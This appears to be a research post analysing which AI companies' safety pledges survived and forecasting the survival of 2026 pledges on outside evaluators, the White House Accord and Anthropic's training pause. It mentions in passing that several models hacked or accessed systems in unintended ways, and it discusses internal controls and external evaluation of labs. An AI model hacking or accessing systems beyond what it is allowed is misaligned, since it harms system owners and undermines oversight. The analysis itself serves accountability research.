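| None | +75 | +33 | +23 | −5 |
| Nonprofit control counts as broken | −25 | +27 | −27 | −12 |
| Investors count as enforcers of the cap | +23 | +33 | +23 | −5 |
| Anthropic's trustees count as enforcers | +47 | +33 | +23 | −5 |
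| Google's late safety report counts as broken | +81 | +27 | +30 | +29 |
| Anthropic's three-day delay counts as kept | +69 | +40 | +17 | +2 |
| Google's weapons ban counts as costly | +75 | +33 | +5 | −5 |
| The pause pledge counts as vague | +75 | +33 | +23 | +6 |
| Both ASL-3 pledges count as distant | +75 | +6 | +23 | −5 |
| Anthropic's military limits, or its sabotage reports, count as untested | +80 | +29 | +29 | −10 |

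Having an enforcer ranks first in seven of the nine rescorings, and having a near trigger ranks first in the other two. This ranking is fragile, because rescoring one pledge turns the enforcer's 75-point advantage into a 25-point disadvantage. A near trigger helps in every row, but the comparison rests on very few pledges with distant triggers. The effects of cost and specificity can be positive or negative.

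The ranking of features depends less on which pledges are included than on how they are scored. The table leaves out OpenAI's patent promise, its ban on military uses and its AGI clause with Microsoft, as well as Google's promise to explain outsiders' part in its risk assessments. All four failed, and none had an enforcer with a reason to act. Adding them would still rank having an enforcer first and specificity last.

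### Why the features are hard to separate

The only pledge with an enforcer was also specific, costly and near, so its survival is evidence for all four features. Ten other decided pledges were all specific, cheap and near, with no enforcer. Because their scores are identical, the four features can't explain why three of them survived and seven didn't.

Anthropic kept three of its five pledges in that group, and the other companies kept none of theirs. If the three surviving pledges had been a random draw from the group, there would have been a one-in-twelve chance that all three were Anthropic's. Perhaps Anthropic's managers care more about keeping promises, or perhaps it makes more small promises that are easy to keep.

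Zhu's figures complicate any praise for Anthropic, because a company can keep more promises than its competitors when tested and also rewrite more of them. In the two large revisions that Zhu traced for this comparison, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 103 of 142 commitments, or 73 percent. OpenAI did the same to 30 of 41 in one revision, also 73 percent. The share was 32 percent at Google DeepMind and 22 percent at Meta. Counting Anthropic's smaller revisions would lower its share. In one of them, Zhu found only five material changes to a policy with 61 commitments.

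Pledges with distant triggers also tend to be vague and lack an effective enforcer. A company can't precisely describe an event it doesn't yet understand, and few outsiders will bargain for the power to enforce a promise that may not matter for ten years. None of the three distant pledges in the table had an effective enforcer. One was vague throughout, and another left its later stages undefined.

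Pledges by one company are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six come from a single document, so one decision to rewrite it could end several at once. The Wilson interval does not account for this, so it is too narrow. Zhu had the same problem when comparing two kinds of changelog, because changes made in one revision tend to resemble each other. Zhu therefore treated each of eight revisions as a unit and checked all 56 ways of dividing them between the two kinds. A difference as large as the observed one appeared in 13 percent of them, too often to rule out chance. The pledges here come from only four companies, too few for even that test. Without OpenAI, no costly or enforced pledges remain to compare.

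Finally, the outcomes were known before the scoring. Anyone who knows that Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge may find the original wording vaguer than a reader in 2023 would have. Judgements like this changed a result in Zhu's study. Under the first set of scores, the two kinds of changelog differed enough to pass a conventional statistical test, though one that ignored the grouping of changes. After Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the difference no longer passed. Even the corrected figures are somewhat uncertain, because language models did the first scoring and all the independent checks, and no second person scored the changes.

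### Four other explanations

Factors other than these features may have decided which pledges survived. The obvious ones are a need for capital, a competitor's move, a change of leadership and what the lab genuinely learned after making the pledge.

**Need for capital.** If companies break pledges to raise money, they should break them around fundraising and keep the ones investors don't mind. Two of OpenAI's pledges fit this pattern. To attract investment, it gave up being a nonprofit without investors, and later gave up the cap on investors' returns. But it proposed ending nonprofit control at around the same time as the cap, and nonprofit control survived. The involvement of the attorneys general explains this difference better than the need for money does.

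Google and Meta have the worse record, keeping one of six pledges between them, although both could pay for AI research out of their advertising profits. Recent events don't fit neatly with the explanation that labs break pledges because they need capital, either. *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns. Scripps News reported that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and soon afterwards paused the general release of new advanced models, causing what Amodei called "costly delays". A defender of the capital explanation could answer that a company can wait more easily when it has just raised money.

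**A competitor's move.** If competition is to blame for broken pledges, we would expect companies to drop the pledges that would put them behind a rival and keep the others. The survivors fit this well, since none of the five would have stopped a company from building its next model, even though Anthropic's military limits were very expensive. It also matches the reason Anthropic gave for ending its pause pledge. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Zhu found that Google DeepMind added a provision for weighing its models' risks against those of its competitors' models.

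Competition can't easily explain why a pledge ended when it did, because competition has been intense for years. It also doesn't explain why Google broke DeepMind's promise about patient records.

The record mostly contradicts the idea that pledges last until **a change of leadership** and are dropped soon after. Anthropic and Meta both revised pledges under the same chief executives who had made them. Demis Hassabis, who had obtained Google's original promise on military use, co-wrote the post that ended its weapons ban. OpenAI's history partly supports the idea, because its promises on computing power and nonprofit control both came under more pressure after its board changed in November 2023.

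If companies revise a pledge because they have learned something, they should be able to name a fact that was new to them. Anthropic could do so for its three-month testing rule, but it is harder to see what Google learned between 2018 and 2025 that would justify building weapons. Outsiders often can't judge, because companies don't give their reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about xAI and Google DeepMind, which both weakened commitments without clear justification.

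Learning could also lead companies to tighten their rules, but Zhu found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This doesn't refute the learning explanation, because the first frameworks may have been too strict, and companies also added 173 new commitments. The way companies disclosed the changes is harder to reconcile with learning. Where they published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. A company with good new reasons for loosening a rule would want readers to know them, though Zhu cautions that the gap doesn't prove companies intended to hide anything.

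## What do these features suggest about the pledges made in 2026?

In autumn 2026, AI companies made new pledges about outside evaluators, internal controls and the pace of their research. Few of these pledges have required the companies to give up much yet, so nobody knows whether they will last. There are too few older pledges to derive a formula from, but enough to make a rough forecast that later events could prove wrong.

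### How to forecast a pledge

Judging whether a pledge was kept starts with its exact wording and date. On November 5, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company planned to share its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That phrase sets no firm deadline, so a forecaster has to choose one, such as the end of January 2027, before checking whether the analysis has been published.

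Two results help estimate the base rate, or the share of pledges that are kept. About 60 percent of companies met their climate targets, while AI labs kept five of the 17 decided pledges scored earlier. The lab result is more relevant, but its sample is small and probably overrepresents failures. One way to combine the two is to count the climate result as ten AI pledges, six of them kept. Adding the 17 real pledges gives 11 kept out of 27, or 41 percent. Counting the climate result as thirty pledges instead gives 49 percent. A pledge that has come due therefore starts with a 40 to 50 percent chance of having been kept.

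The next step is to adjust for the four features, but only where the new pledge differs from the old ones. Most of the labs' earlier pledges were specific, required little sacrifice, were due soon and had no enforcer, so a new pledge like them needs no adjustment. A clear difference is reason to double or halve the odds. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 gives 67 percent. Larger adjustments would be hard to justify, because rescoring one pledge reversed the apparent effect of an enforcer. It also matters whether keeping the pledge would delay the company's next model, since none of the five surviving pledges did.

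Finally, a forecast needs a definition of failure and a deadline. Some pledges won't be tested by then, so the chance of failure is the chance that a pledge is tested multiplied by the chance that the company breaks it if tested.

### A worked case: Anthropic's outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on September 12 to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. If this pledge works, it will make breaches of Anthropic's other pledges easier to detect.

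Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic would be paying its own evaluator, and that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

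Amodei had also said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The dispute is hard to avoid because the facts that show how dangerous a model is may also help a competitor build one.

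Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

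Redactions can still remove important evidence. Before making this pledge, Anthropic had arranged a separate review by METR. The review, published in November, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could also help other developers speed up.

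METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The pledge will have failed if, by September 12, 2027, no outside evaluator has employee-like access, or if Anthropic has stopped METR from publishing a conclusion about risk. In most respects it resembles the older pledges. Its wording on access is fairly specific, it came due almost at once, and it cost little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It differs in two ways. METR would know immediately if it lost its access and could tell the public, although it doesn't count as an enforcer because it can't penalize Anthropic. Keeping the pledge also leaves Anthropic free to build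 its next model. Together these differences justify doubling the odds that the pledge survives, which raises the estimate from 40–50 percent to 57–67 percent.

That estimate applies only if the pledge faces a serious test, such as METR reporting a danger just before a profitable launch. The chance of such a test within the year is perhaps 50 to 70 percent.

| | Chance of a test | Chance of failing it | Chance of failure by September 2027 |
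|---|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Less favourable | 70% | 43% | 30% |

Anthropic therefore has a 70 to 83 percent chance of keeping the pledge for its first year. This forecast may be slightly too low. Only two of the 17 older pledges, OpenAI's promise of computing power and Meta's promise of open models, seem to have ended within about a year, which gives a rough one-year survival rate of 88 percent.

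### OpenAI's outside evaluators

OpenAI followed Anthropic within days, saying that its outside assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, the month it fired three of its safety researchers, it was still finalizing contracts with those assessors.

This pledge has much the same features as Anthropic's, so the estimate again starts at 57 to 67 percent. The chance that no test will come is no reason to raise it, because OpenAI has to let someone in to keep the pledge. The lower end seems more likely, since OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power also depended on managers handing something over, and by most accounts they never did. The pledge will have failed if, by September 12, 2027, no outside assessor has confirmed that it is working inside the company.

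### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. Each company agreed to do four things:

- run "robust internal controls" on its models, covering areas such as hacking and biological threats;
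- have an internal team check that the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

Trump called the Accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it contains no penalties. The White House didn't directly answer when reporters asked how it would monitor the companies, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

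Anyone can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee, but its controls are much harder to judge. The companies agreed that their controls should ensure models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, as several models had in the previous year. They promised only controls with that purpose, so a company whose model breaks into a hospital's servers could say that it had such controls and they failed. An outside auditor might disagree, but the company chooses the auditor and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

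Signing required almost nothing new from the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators and large companies already have board committees. Pressure on the pledges will come when an auditor finds a fault that would delay a product. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that internal teams and hired evaluators are both vulnerable to undue pressure on their work.

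The 2023 White House commitments are the closest comparison for the parts that outsiders can check. Companies scored 53 percent on them on average, and the largest labs did better, so a fair estimate of each signatory's chance of keeping these parts is 50 to 70 percent. At that rate, three or four of the six should have publicly named both an auditor and a committee by the Accord's first anniversary. If the companies acted independently, the chance that all six would do so is between 2 percent (0.5⁶) and 12 percent (0.7⁶). The actual chance is probably somewhat higher, because they watch one another and face the same political pressure.

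The Accord's wording will almost certainly survive, as that of the 2023 commitments has, because it requires so little that no company gains much by repudiating it.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei described the company's new measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

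Much of the delay had already happened when Anthropic announced it, so the pledge is partly a report of what the company had already done. The remaining commitment is not to start before January. Anthropic has a 90 to 95 percent chance of keeping it, because it has only a few weeks left to wait and METR's staff might notice an early start.

Anthropic also said it would wait longer if its safety and security improvements weren't good enough by January. That promise is much weaker, because Anthropic decides what is good enough. If training starts on time, outsiders won't know whether the improvements were sufficient or the company grew impatient.

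The second measure limits the use of new models to build their successors. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it judges this safe. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) presented the wait as a new practice, but Mynavi News describes it as a trial, so ending it openly would break no promise, although it would show that the practice hadn't lasted.

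Anthropic could lose a fair amount of work by waiting. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model. If a new model really doubled their output, they would lose about a week's work by going without it for two weeks. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so it might lose that week several times a year. Self-reported productivity is unreliable, though, and the gain from a single new model is probably smaller.

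METR's employees are the only outsiders well placed to check the wait, and even they may struggle to tell capability research from safety research. A project that makes a model better at finding flaws in code could count as either.

The pledge is more visible than most because METR is inside the company, but keeping it slows Anthropic down relative to its competitors. These two differences roughly cancel out in their effect on the pledge's chance of surviving. Anthropic finishes models so often that the wait will almost certainly be tested. Overall, there is a 40 to 50 percent chance that Anthropic will still be observing a wait of at least 14 days, as a trial or a written rule, on November 30, 2027.

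Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the practices Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". A 90-day wait would be safer if Anthropic kept to it, but the company would have much more reason to abandon it while its competitors didn't wait at all.

### Why a report of conduct is not a pledge

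An OpenAI executive told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't refuse enough requests and its alignment hadn't progressed enough. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him calling this "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously". It is evidence, and arguably better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a product. But OpenAI could release a similar model next year without breaking a promise.

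The same distinction applies to computing power. Suppose OpenAI reports that it has shifted 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety work. If the report is true, safety researchers now have more computing power than they would get from a larger promise that went unkept. But OpenAI could reverse the shift the following week without breaking its word. To turn the report into a pledge, the company would have to say what share it will maintain, until when, and what counts as safety work.

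### When to check the forecasts

| Pledge | What would show that it had failed | Date to check | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: start pretraining no earlier than January | Evidence of an earlier start | January 31, 2027 | 90–95% |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators | No evaluator has employee-like access, or Anthropic has blocked a conclusion about risk | September 12, 2027 | 70–83% |
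| OpenAI: outside evaluators | No assessor has confirmed that it is working inside the company | September 12, 2027 | 57–67% |
| White House Accord, for each company | The company has not named both an outside auditor and a board committee | September 29, 2027 | 50–70% |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Anthropic has ended or shortened the wait, or used a new model too early | November 30, 2027 | 40–50% |

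One wrong forecast would be weak evidence against the method. The forecast chance that Anthropic drops its evaluators, for example, is roughly one in four. But if companies failed to keep four of the five pledges, the starting estimate would almost certainly be too high.

### What could change the odds

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its shareholders can sue if it lies about keeping a pledge, but they would have little basis to sue if it openly dropped one. Investors also react quickly to what it publishes. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell on November 30 after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

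OpenAI has put off its own listing, and it has previously abandoned pledges in order to attract investors. If it prepares to list in 2027, any promise that could delay a product should be rated less likely to survive, although its investors might find outside evaluators reassuring.

Antitrust law threatens promises that labs make together more than those they make alone. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and in September Amodei called some forms of coordination on pace "legally challenging" without government support. A lawsuit accusing labs of slowing down together could therefore deter the promises that game theory suggests are most likely to hold, in which each company waits because the others do. It would be less of a threat to Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, which the company adopted alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs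 hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since done so to a small extent.

Legislation could change the odds most, because it could give the authorities power to enforce pledges. Amodei's proposals would require outside evaluators and let the authorities stop a company from training or using a model that lacked adequate safeguards. If Congress passed such a law early in 2027, that would justify again doubling the odds that Anthropic keeps its pledge on outside evaluators when tested, raising the probability to 73 to 80 percent.

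The prospects for such a law are unclear. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that November's midterm elections favoured candidates who support AI regulation, but Trump has said that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president. The Accord he signed, however, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress put only those four steps into law, companies would have to appoint auditors, but Anthropic could still end its 14-day wait at any time.
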